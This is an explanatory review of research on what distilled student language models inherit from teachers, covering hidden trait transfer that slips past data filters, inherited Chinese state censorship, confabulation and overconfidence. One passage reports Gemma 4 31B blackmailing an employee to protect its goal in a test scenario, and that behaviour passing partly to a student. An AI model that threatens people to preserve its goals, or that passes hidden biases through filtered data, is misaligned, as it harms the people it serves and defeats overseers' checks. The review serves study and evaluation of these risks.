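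On two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, the students showed no consistent difference by teacher. The teachers didn't differ significantly on those tests either, so the result is weak evidence about whether refusal can pass in the same way. Another test gave students the option of using a tool with an openly harmful name. Students of the harm-accepting teacher chose it more often than students of the harm-avoiding teacher, but the results were less clear when the same tool had a harmless name.

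This attitude passed between model families when a love of owls didn't, probably in part because a written explanation gives a teacher far more choice of words than a sequence of numbers does. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Tang and Yen found that, given the same preceding text, the two Qwen teachers would have chosen different next words at only about 2% of positions. Many of the words at those positions were ordinary ones, such as "how" and "rather". Leaving those positions out of the training narrowed the gap between students but didn't close it, and neither did having another model rewrite the answers.

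### Tests with political and cultural views

Researchers deliberately gave the models most of the traits in these experiments, and few of the traits were political. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) also lists the simplicity of the traits as a limitation of the study by Cloud and colleagues. A favourite animal can be named in one word, but a political leaning shows up across many questions and may not correspond to a single direction inside the model.

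The planted traits closest to political views and cultural outlook are preferences for the United Kingdom, Catholicism and Ronald Reagan. Draganov and colleagues gave teachers a system prompt with one of these preferences, had them answer ordinary prompts from the Alpaca dataset, and removed every answer in which a rule or a model judge found a reference to the preference. The preferences still passed to students, even between Google's Gemma models and OpenAI's GPT models. Draganov and colleagues call this phantom transfer. Feng and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on the same data and found that all three preferences passed more strongly with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, as they had found for a preference for cats.

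These answers contained faint hints of the model's preference. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the list for an unbiased model's answer to the same prompt, and averaged the differences over the whole dataset. They then looked for the words closest to that average. For GPT-4.1, these included "telly", "bloke" and "Mum" when the model had a preference for the UK, and "compassion", "dignity" and "morals" when it had a preference for Catholicism.

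When Jürß and Liò compared the teacher with an unbiased version of it, a word related to the hidden preference was among the 20 closest in 97% of cases, with false alarms in 7%. When they used two other models for comparison instead, their best method found a related word in 57% of cases, with false alarms in 11%. It usually identified only the general subject and sometimes confused Reagan with Stalin. It also doesn't show whether a dataset favours or opposes a subject.

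The hints could explain how these preferences pass between model families. Any model trained on enough English associates "bloke" with Britain, so a student can pick up the preference from such words without sharing the teacher's starting model. The same may be true of the two attitudes to harm in Tang and Yen's experiment, though they didn't test for this. If the hints are the explanation, filters miss cultural views because the signs are spread over thousands of answers, with too few in any one to notice.

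Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, tested a political trait that the teacher already had, rather than an artificial one such as a liking for Britain added by a system prompt. The teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, refuses to answer or repeats state media claims when asked about subjects such as Tiananmen or the Uyghurs, and it denies about 44% of the documented facts in a set of 90 questions. Conmy trained the base version of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on Qwen's answers to 20,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 training data, after removing the only four examples that a model-based filter flagged as touching on sensitive Chinese subjects. The student still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% for the same base model before this training.

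This is the most direct evidence so far that a real political trait can pass through answers about other things, but it isn't conclusive. A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, so it has fewer chances to deny anything, and part of the increase may come from learning to give confident answers. A better comparison is with a student trained on another teacher's answers to the same prompts. Conmy did this with 660 additional prompts about China. The student's rate rose to 48% when Qwen answered them and fell to about 5% when Google's Gemma 3 27B did. The choice of teacher made a large difference, but because these prompts were about China, the comparison doesn't test whether the trait passes through answers about unrelated subjects.

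Conmy's tests of two other traits suggest that traits can pass between model families, but unevenly. Gemma 3 27B often expresses despair when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. The base version of Qwen3.5-9B picked up a milder form of this from Gemma's answers, even after Conmy removed every example in which a judge found negative emotion. A student trained on answers from Llama 3.1 70B showed less despair, so the effect depends on the teacher.

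Blackmail was harder to pass on. In a test scenario where a model can threaten an employee to protect its goal, Gemma 4 31B does so almost every time, but the Qwen student trained on its answers did so in at most 1% of runs. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which had already been trained as an assistant, went from about 5% to 26% after training on Gemma's answers. Deleting the role-playing prompts from its training data made no difference.

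The answers that taught Llama to deny facts about China may have been more closely related to that subject than they seem. Conmy's filter searched only for sensitive Chinese subjects, and Conmy reports that follow-up work by Casademunt and de la Fuente points to more general political content as a possible cause. If that is right, Llama learned the denials from Qwen's answers about politics elsewhere, and a developer might find the source by checking all the political answers.

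## What students of DeepSeek models took over of its censorship

DeepSeek's models avoid many of the same subjects as the Alibaba model in Conmy's experiment. They make a good test case for inheritance because their censorship is strong, documented in detail, and easier to score than a general lean to the left or right. Studies of their students have found anything from almost no censorship to a great deal.

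### How DeepSeek's models censor

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of censored answer from DeepSeek R1. In both, R1 skips the written reasoning it normally produces. When asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it gave a template-like statement that Taiwan has been part of China "since ancient times" and that reunification will surely come. When asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it refused to answer.

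To see how common this is, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects. Even on the Great Leap Forward, the least censored subject, it censored two thirds of the questions.

Other audits report lower rates, partly because they count different things. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. DeepSeek's service returned an error or an empty reply for 12 of them (1.9%). For another 72 (11%), R1's reasoning contained key words from the topic but its answer contained none. This measure would miss the template answer about Taiwan, which mentions Taiwan several times. Qiu and colleagues also had another DeepSeek model write answers from R1's reasoning. R1's own answers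 mentioned government accountability and transparency less often than those did.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measures how often a model agrees with Chinese Communist Party talking points. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading talking points as American models did. The rates were still low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2–3% for the American models. In December, on a larger set of questions, an updated R1 agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, and CAISI called it the most censored Chinese model it had tested. For its later evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI lists five domains, all of them capabilities such as mathematics and software engineering.

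*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that DeepSeek's model explicitly refused 90.3% of English requests about China and 11.1% of those about other countries.

Refusals are only part of the censorship. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) had people read 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models, and they found propaganda framing in 78% of DeepSeek's answers and factual errors in 34%. R1 also does not always skip its reasoning when it follows the official line. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1 failed all ten questions about Taiwan's status in both Chinese and English, and that its reasoning sometimes included a statement that it needed to convey Beijing's position.

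The way R1 censors an answer affects whether the censorship ends up in training data collected from the model. An error message leaves nothing to train on, and a stock refusal is easy to find and delete. But an ordinary quality filter would probably keep a template answer, because it is a fluent paragraph. Of the censored answers that Naseh and colleagues collected, 97% were template answers.

### Four tests of the same students

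Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models, which it made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples. Naseh and colleagues tested these models on 10,030 English prompts, mostly from Reddit and Twitter. To choose the prompts, they removed any that at least one of three American models flagged as harmful, then kept only those that R1 censored.

Each student censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of these prompts, or about 15 to 30. Most concerned the Tiananmen massacre. In one case, the student introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 in its reasoning and then refused to answer. The researchers think a few censored answers may have been in the training data. Fortune (2025) also found that the 8-billion-parameter student would answer questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs.

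The researchers selected prompts that R1 always censored, so its 100% rate makes the drop look larger than it would on an independent set. DeepSeek V3, a general model that contributed to R1's training, censored only 13% of the same prompts. They also scored answers by looking for templates and refusals, so a student that played down a massacre in its own words could have counted as uncensored.

Three other tests found much more censorship in some of the same students. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) tested three of the Qwen students on 1,455 prompts about subjects sensitive in China. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared the larger Llama student with its starting model, Llama 3.3 70B. The company Perplexity tested that student before retraining it to remove the censorship, and reports the score in *R1 1776 Distill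 Llama 70B*.

| Test | Students | What counted as censorship | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | All six | Template answers and refusals | 0.15–0.30% of prompts |
| Cyberey and Evans | Qwen 1.5B, 7B and 32B | Refusal phrases | 25%, 32% and 44% of prompts |
| Rager and colleagues | Llama 70B | Refusing at least half of the requests on a topic | Refusals in all 11 China-related categories |
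| Perplexity | Llama 70B | Evasive or sanitised answers | A score of 80.53 |

Different prompts explain part of the gap. Cyberey and Evans seem to have taken theirs largely from a collection that Naseh and colleagues rejected because OpenAI's o3-mini censored about 83% of it, often for ordinary safety reasons. But safety can't be the whole explanation, because the three Qwen students refused openly harmful prompts less often (7–26%) than the China-related ones.

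A line break at the start of the students' answers may matter more. Nearly all the refusals that Cyberey and Evans counted came when the student skipped its reasoning, which it did on 60–75% of the sensitive prompts and at most 3% of harmless ones. To prevent this, DeepSeek recommends starting every answer with the marker that opens the reasoning, followed by a line break. Cyberey and Evans supplied the marker without the line break. If Naseh and colleagues used both, that could account for much of the difference between the studies. It would also fit their finding that the students almost never gave a censored answer without reasoning first. Neither study compared answers with and without the line break.

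I'd therefore be wrong to read the 0.3% as proof that nothing passed.

Llama 3.3 70B answered requests in all 11 categories that its DeepSeek-trained version refused, so the refusals appeared after the training. The Qwen students are harder to judge because Alibaba's models have restrictions of their own. But these students skip the reasoning on sensitive subjects, as R1 does, and they could hardly have learned that from Qwen 2.5, which doesn't write a separate reasoning section.

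Counting only refusals also understates what the Qwen students picked up. On a further 33–44% of the sensitive prompts, they answered without reasoning first, and Cyberey and Evans found that these answers often followed the government's line. The students probably inherited some of R1's censorship, but the amount varies too much with the prompts and settings to give as a single percentage.

### Thirty answers about Taiwan

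DeepSeek chose the training data for those six students, so they can't show how many censored answers it takes to pass on the behaviour. Naseh and colleagues tested this directly:

1. They took 1,000 worked reasoning examples from an existing dataset.
2. They added between 0 and 30 of R1's censored answers to prompts about Taiwan.
3. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each mixture, going through it five times.
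4. They tested each student on 200 other prompts about Taiwan, 200 prompts on ten other sensitive subjects, and a set of ordinary science questions. GPT-4.1 judged which answers were censored.

With 30 censored answers, about 3% of the data, the student censored 191 of the 200 Taiwan prompts (95.5%). With ten, it censored 82%. Choosing the ten to cover different aspects of Taiwan raised the rate slightly, to 84.5%. Replacing the template answers with one fixed refusal sentence raised it to 98.5%, perhaps because a single repeated sentence is easier to learn.

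As the number of added answers rose, the students also censored more prompts on the sensitive subjects other than Taiwan. They skipped their reasoning more often on the science questions, although their answers weren't necessarily wrong. They had learned part of the form of R1's censored answers as well as the content.

A developer who ran only ordinary performance tests would have had little reason to suspect that the student trained with 30 censored answers now recited official statements about Taiwan. It scored 81.2% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 84.6% for the student trained with none. On difficult science questions, it scored 43.4%, compared with 41.9% for the other student.

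The experiment shows that a small amount of directly relevant data is enough, much as Chen and colleagues found with slanted answers about American politics. The same 3% share might not be enough in another dataset, because here all the added answers were about one subject and used similar wording, and the other 1,000 examples included no competing answers about Taiwan.

### A student that learned only finance

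*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), a study by the San Francisco company CTGT, tested a case in which the teacher censors heavily but the training data contains nothing about the censored subjects. The researchers trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash. They ran the teacher on their own machines so that no provider's filter could affect its answers.

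The test for censorship used 152 pairs of questions, each matching a question about a sensitive subject in China with a similar one about another country. For example, one pair covers Tiananmen and the Gwangju massacre in South Korea, and another covers forced labour in Xinjiang and in the Uzbek cotton industry. A model that avoids all grim subjects will do badly on both questions, while one that protects the Chinese government will do worse on the question about China.

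The teacher's answers were less open about a famine in China than about one in the Soviet Union. Its answer on the Great Leap Forward attributed the famine to bad weather and mismanagement, gave no death toll, and praised the government's later commitment to food security. Its answer on the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine, named Stalin and forced collectivisation and gave a death toll of three to five million. Four judge models, from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored the answers for openness out of 100. The teacher's answer averaged 28 on the Great Leap Forward and 82 on the Holodomor. The student's answer on the Great Leap Forward, which named collectivisation and inflated grain quotas, averaged 92.

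For the overall results, the scale runs the other way, so that a high score means more censorship. If $s_i$ is the average score for the answer about China in pair $i$, and $c_i$ the score for the matching answer, the gap is

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - c_i).$$

Half of the pairs were about politics and half were about politically significant economic events, such as a freeze on deposits at village banks in Henan. The table shows the results for the pairs about politics.

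| Model | Questions about China | Matching questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained on its own corrected answers | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained on DeepSeek's answers | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

A GPT-OSS model trained on DeepSeek's answers was no more selective about China than the original GPT-OSS. The test also covers softer slant that a count of refusals would miss, because the judges marked answers down for whitewashing. In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, one of the researchers, posting as cgorlla, reports that the judges' scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 scores from people.

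Across all 152 pairs, the teacher's gap was 32 points, and the three versions of GPT-OSS-120B had gaps of 2.6 to 3.9. That implies a gap of roughly 7 points on the economic half for every version, including the starting model, which had never trained on DeepSeek's answers. The matching questions may have been easier to answer fully. A developer who hadn't tested the starting model could have mistaken this gap for mild inheritance.

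### Why the finance result is limited

Several readers objected under cgorlla's post that the result was obvious because the training data contained nothing sensitive about China. Another of the researchers replied that this was deliberate, as they wanted to know whether a model could pick up censorship from answers about other subjects. That is a reasonable question, since there is evidence that other traits can be passed on this way, but the experiment gave censorship little opportunity to spread.

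The dataset had 220 training prompts and 181 retained answers, according to a passage from the write-up that one critic quoted. That is far fewer than Conmy or Cloud and colleagues used. The teacher and student also started from different models, which usually prevents the kind of transfer that Cloud and colleagues found.

It is also unclear how much the student learned from DeepSeek. GPT-OSS-120B did just as well in finance when it trained on its own corrected answers, so the student may have picked up little that was specific to DeepSeek, including its politics.

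Semafor points out that the study covers a single pair of models and doesn't establish why the student didn't pick up the censorship. CTGT also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells distilled models, and firms in regulated industries have hesitated to use models with Chinese origins. CTGT's products don't have Chinese teachers, but the company still benefits if customers see distillation as safe. It has published its prompts, scoring instructions and code, so others can repeat the test on their own student models. But it released the weights of only the 20-billion-parameter model, so they can query the 120-billion-parameter version only through CTGT's website.

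### How the results fit together

Much of the difference between these studies' results comes from the prompts used to create the training data. A student trained on data that included R1's answers about Taiwan learned to censor that topic, while one trained only on finance data kept the behaviour of its American starting model. DeepSeek's own six students are probably somewhere in between, but it is unclear how many of their 800,000 training examples touched on China.

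Conmy's Llama student fits this pattern less well, because it learned to deny facts about China from answers to general prompts. The political prompts among them may be the reason, but the student also started as a base model, with no established way of answering questions about China. GPT-OSS-120B already answered such questions openly, and training on a few hundred financial problems did not change that. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the teacher and student fixed and varying only the prompts, from finance to general politics to China.

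News reports on the subject can seem to contradict each other if they leave out the prompts, though they can both be true of different training sets. Semafor presented CTGT's result as undercutting a major US government concern about Chinese models. Staunstrup (2026), in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*, reported that a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers can inherit its silence on sensitive subjects.

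A student can also pick up Beijing's views without a Chinese teacher model. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which Llama 2 13B gave more Beijing-friendly answers after further training on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. In the same study, several GPT and Claude models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. An official-sounding phrase in a student's answer is therefore weak evidence that the student learned it from DeepSeek.

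A developer who wants only financial skill from a DeepSeek teacher seems to run little risk of passing on its censorship, though a financial dataset can still contain political material. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found only 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by Chinese companies' models to answer financial questions. Fifteen came from three DeepSeek models, which all refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. A training set drawn mainly from the reports of Chinese state-owned companies could contain many more such cases. In the Taiwan experiment, ten censored answers among a thousand were enough to change the student.

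## Checking for inherited factual errors and false confidence

A developer can check every fact in the training answers and still end up with a student that states more falsehoods than before. A student's factual errors can arise in three ways, and each needs a different check:

- A copied error is a false statement that the student repeats from the teacher's answers.
- A confabulated error is a confident guess. The teacher's answers were true, but they taught the student to sound sure about things it doesn't know.
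- A stale error is a statement that was true at the time of the teacher's training but no longer is.

Copied errors follow from the training objective, which rewards copying a wrong date as much as a right one. Confabulated errors are harder to explain because they occur without any false statements in the training data.

### How true answers can teach a student to guess

Take an invented example. A teacher knows that the town hall in Marlbeck opened in 1874, because its pretraining text included a local history. The student's didn't. ("Knows" means only that the model reliably gives the right answer.)

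1. The developer asks the teacher when the hall opened. It answers "Marlbeck Town Hall opened in 1874", which passes a fact check.
2. Before training, the student gives 1874 a probability of 1% and spreads the rest over other plausible years. The year therefore adds a lot to the loss.
3. Training can reduce this loss by storing the date, which does no harm. It can also make the student more likely to answer any such question with a definite year. That helps on hundreds of similar examples at once, and no example rewards "I don't know".
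4. A user asks about the town hall in Fernleigh, which opened in 1891. The student has no information about it, but replies "Fernleigh Town Hall opened in 1868".

Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, described this problem for models that imitate people. If $x$ is the answer and $h$ the fact that the student lacks, a perfect imitator without access to $h$ produces

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

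This is the same as drawing a value of $h$ from the student's own guesses and then writing what an informed teacher would have written for that value. The student therefore states a guessed year with the teacher's certainty. A developer can check whether a wrong year is a guess or a copied error by asking the question several times. A guessed year will often change, while a copied error should usually stay the same.

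John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument in a talk in April 2023 and applied it to distillation. According to The Decoder, he predicted that a smaller model trained on a larger model's answers, as Alpaca was, would also learn to make things up more often. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, spelled out the reasoning and limited it to questions that rely on the model's own knowledge. Summarising a supplied text doesn't raise the same problem.

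Goldberg also described the opposite failure, in which a student may learn to say "I don't know" to a question it could have answered, because the teacher couldn't answer it. He concluded that supervised fine-tuning can't solve either problem, since the developer doesn't know which questions the student can answer. Reinforcement learning at least penalises wrong guesses, because it scores the student's own answers.

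### Imitating style without the knowledge

A month later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, showed how easily people miss such errors. They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. Crowdworkers who didn't know which model had written which answer rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

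But the broad imitation data didn't improve accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and adding more of it sometimes lowered accuracy. In one example, ChatGPT and the best imitator both explained a machine learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, while the imitator's was wrong throughout.

Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in Natural Questions, and a LLaMA model trained on them came much closer to ChatGPT's accuracy on that benchmark. Training on a teacher's answers can therefore make a student more accurate on factual questions, at least when the training questions resemble the test.

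The models were small by current standards, and the study measured their accuracy but not whether they answered "I don't know" when they lacked the knowledge. It shows that a model picks up another model's style more easily than its knowledge, but it doesn't directly test Schulman's explanation.

### What happens when a model trains on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested that explanation in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using short factual questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" They first checked which questions the base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could already answer. They asked each question using ten prompts with different worked examples, and collected the most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown.

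They then fine-tuned the model on correct answers, varying the share of facts it didn't already know. When all the facts were unknown to the model, its accuracy on separate test questions was 37.5% at the best stopping point but fell to 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. Learning new facts also made the model get familiar ones wrong. Between the same two points, its accuracy on facts that the original model had known most reliably fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

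A simple formula fits the results well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ is the number of known facts the model had learned to answer in training, as a share of the training set, and $u$ is the same for unknown facts. An unknown fact therefore did about as much harm as a known one did good. The pattern also held for kinds of question that were missing from the training data.

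The harm took time to appear, because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point, usually after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and leaving them out made almost no difference. Ai2 made only two passes through Olmo 3's data, so similar training may do little harm of this kind. The risk is greater if a developer keeps training until the student reproduces every answer.

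Gekhman and colleagues also took a dataset where half of the facts were unknown and replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The model trained on it answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. When trained with the original answers, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. Out of every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22, but right answers also fell, from 43 to about 36.

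Despite Goldberg's doubts, then, supervised training can teach a model to admit ignorance if the developer first measures what the model knows. That requires a lot of computation, since classifying the whole dataset took more than 15 million model runs. The experiment also covered only one model and very short answers.

Later work suggests how the errors arise. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two findings. Kang and colleagues found that a model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions in training. Sun and colleagues found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. In the example, "1874" might start to appear in answers about other buildings.

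Gekhman and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues that is closer to distillation. Lin's team trained a student model on answers written either by a pretrained model or by a version of it that could look things up. The answers written with lookup made the student less accurate, probably because they contained facts that were new to it.

### Whether a teacher's confidence passes to the student

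Two studies from April 2026 examine confidence. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of self-distillation in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question, writes an answer and states its confidence as a number. The teacher, which also sees extra information such as a worked solution, then grades every token, including that number, by the probability it assigns to it. Because the teacher can see the solution, it is almost certain of the answer, so the student learns to state a certainty that it has no evidence for.

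They measured overconfidence as average stated confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - r_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. After one version of this training, Qwen3-8B's confidence on science questions rose from 90% to 97%. But its accuracy rose more, from 31% to 49%, so the gap shrank from 59 points to 48. Zhang and colleagues describe the training as widening the gap, but their own figures show it shrinking in every comparison.

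Their better evidence is that, on tasks that involved using software tools, the chance that a right answer got a strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9%. By then Qwen3-8B's average confidence was 99.6%, so a user could learn almost nothing from it about whether an answer was right. Results for other combinations of model and task were mixed.

When the researchers replaced the confidence target with the share of the student's own attempts that were right, the gap on the tool tasks fell from 32 points to about −1, with no loss of accuracy. The student's confidence therefore depends heavily on the choice of target. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also found that students of Qwen3-14B reproduced whichever confidence scores they were trained on, including the mistakes. One set of scores was far too low on some questions, and so were the scores given by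 the student trained on it.

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026), the other April study, reports that overconfidence passed from teachers to separate, smaller students. These students gave fluent but false answers, especially to questions that required factual knowledge. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had rewarded the teachers for guessing and that distillation passed on this tendency.

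That explanation is only a hypothesis, and Zhan and colleagues had deliberately trained the teachers to be hard to distil. One of them, a version of Qwen3-8B, still scored 84% on a test of common-sense knowledge, but its student's score fell from 74% to 26%. An ordinary teacher would probably do much less damage. Still, the result shows that we can't always tell from a teacher's own test scores how training on its answers will affect a student.

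A student doesn't always end up with its teacher's level of confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a weaker student will fail in situations the teacher could handle, so confidence estimates that suit the teacher will be too optimistic for the student. The survey found that researchers have barely tested this for small models used as agents.

### Training that passes on skills but not facts

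Whether a student learns its teacher's facts at all depends partly on the training objective. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, compared two ways to measure how far the student's probabilities $p$ are from the teacher's probabilities $q$:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_k q(k)\log\frac{q(k)}{p(k)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_k p(k)\log\frac{p(k)}{q(k)}.$$

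Forward KL weights each possible token by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL weights it by the student's. Suppose the Marlbeck teacher gives the right year, 1874, a probability of 95% and the student gives it 1%. Its weight is then 0.95 in forward KL and 0.01 in reverse KL, so reverse KL penalises the student's wrong years but hardly pulls the student towards the right one.

To separate facts from skills, Tang and Yang invented facts that a model could only memorise, using tables that assign a random digit to each pair of digits. The skill was combining several lookups in a branching calculation. They trained four small models on 20 tables, then made teachers that had also learned either five more tables or the branching calculations.

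With reverse KL, the students solved 79% of branching calculations whose structures were new to them, compared with less than 1% for students of a teacher without the skill. But they correctly answered only 13% of simple questions about the new tables. Switching to forward KL raised accuracy on these questions from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma-2-2B. Whether the student or the teacher had written the training text made almost no difference to these results.

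The failures resembled those of the ChatGPT imitators. In longer calculations with the new tables, a Qwen3-4B student trained with reverse KL laid out every step correctly but filled in wrong numbers.

Training on a teacher's written answers uses forward KL, so it can pass on facts. It can presumably pass on false ones just as well, since the tables were arbitrary and nothing in the training distinguished true facts from false ones. A developer who uses reverse KL may get fewer copied errors, but the student may still sound as if it has the teacher's knowledge.

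Tang and Yang also used 809 questions about facts that became public in 2026, after Qwen3-4B was trained. A teacher fine-tuned on the answers got 85% right. The student got 11% right before reverse-KL distillation from this teacher and 10% after. So a student doesn't necessarily learn newer facts from a teacher that knows them. They didn't try forward KL on these questions.

The reverse case, in which an older teacher makes a newer student's knowledge out of date, seems possible but is untested here. If a teacher's answers name a minister who has since left office, training will push the student towards the old name even if its pretraining text had the new one. A student can also pick up a teacher's mistaken sense of the date, as happened with Gemini's doubts that the year was 2026.

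### Why the student's size matters

The same teacher can make a large student more accurate and a small one less accurate. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (Elaraby, Elhady and Litman, 2026) had GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B each summarise 1,000 Canadian court opinions, then trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the summaries. The students were tested on 1,049 other opinions in which experts had marked the important arguments. A language model checked whether each student's summary included, omitted or contradicted those arguments. The table shows the rate of contradictions, which are counted here as factual errors.

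| Student | Before training | Trained on GPT-5-mini's summaries | Trained on Qwen3-14B's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.2% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.8% | 13.8% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.9% | 10.9% | 9.1% |

The two teachers' own summaries scored almost the same (0.742 and 0.738), so their quality doesn't explain the difference between the students. Elaraby and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-14B's writing was easier for other Qwen3 models to learn.

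The smallest student made more errors after training on GPT-5-mini's summaries because it covered more of the important arguments. It omitted 56% of them before training and 36% after. If both percentages refer to the same set of arguments, it got about 23% of the arguments it covered wrong both before and after training. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, that share fell to about 18%.

These student models were also given the court opinion, so missing knowledge can't explain their errors. A developer should still test each size of student model separately, and count omissions as well as errors.

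### A procedure for checking a student

The following checks separate the three kinds of error. They need the starting model as well as the teacher and the student.

1. Choose three sets of questions: some from the training data, some similar ones that the training data doesn't contain, and some whose answers have changed since the teacher's training. The first set is the best place to find copied errors, the second confabulated ones and the third stale ones.
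2. Sample several answers to each question from all three models, with the same wording and settings. The starting model's answers show roughly what the student knew before, as in the test by Gekhman and colleagues.
3. Split each answer into claims that can be true or false separately. "The hall, a former corn exchange, opened in 1874" contains two. Record important omissions too.
4. Check each claim against a source that doesn't come from the teacher or a related model, such as an official record or a reference work. Note the date of the source, and whether a false claim used to be true.
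5. Compare the models claim by claim. Similar error rates prove little, because two models can each be wrong 10% of the time about entirely different things. Look for the same wrong answer.
6. Count how often each model admits not knowing, separately for questions that the starting model could and couldn't answer. Ask for a confidence figure as well, and calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy.

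Suppose the teacher makes 40 false claims and the student repeats 24 of them. If the starting model already made 15 of those 24, training on the teacher's answers can account for at most the other nine. The table gives the most likely explanation for common patterns.

| Starting model | Teacher | Student | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, or wrong in another way | Wrong | Same wrong answer as the teacher | Copied error |
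| Admits not knowing | Right | Confident wrong answer, often different each time | Confabulated error |
| Current answer | Outdated answer | Same outdated answer | Stale error from the teacher |
| Outdated answer | Current answer | Outdated answer | Stale error from the student's own pretraining |

Step 6 matters because a student can reduce its errors by refusing more questions. In a good result, admissions of ignorance increase on questions the starting model couldn't answer but are rare on those it could.

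### Why the judge shouldn't come from the teacher's family

Most developers will need a language model to check thousands of claims. If that model comes from the same family as the teacher and checks claims without consulting sources, it may share the teacher's errors and mark them as correct when the student repeats them.

Suppose a student model makes 1,000 claims, of which 60 are errors copied from the teacher and 40 are errors of its own. A judge that shares all the teacher's mistakes will find only the 40, so the measured error rate will be 4% instead of 10%, and the developer will conclude that the student copied no errors.

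Zhan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that a larger model can favour the mistakes of a smaller model from the same family. They compared right and wrong answers that Qwen3-1.7B had given to the same questions, using the score that distillation would use. With Qwen3-32B, the wrong answer scored higher for 66% of the questions on one general knowledge test and 35% of a set of mathematics problems. But they didn't ask Qwen3-32B to check the answers, and they didn't compare it with a model from another family.

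Style can also mislead a judge. GPT-4 and crowdworkers both rated Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models highly, so beliefs that GPT-4 shares with those models can't fully explain its ratings.

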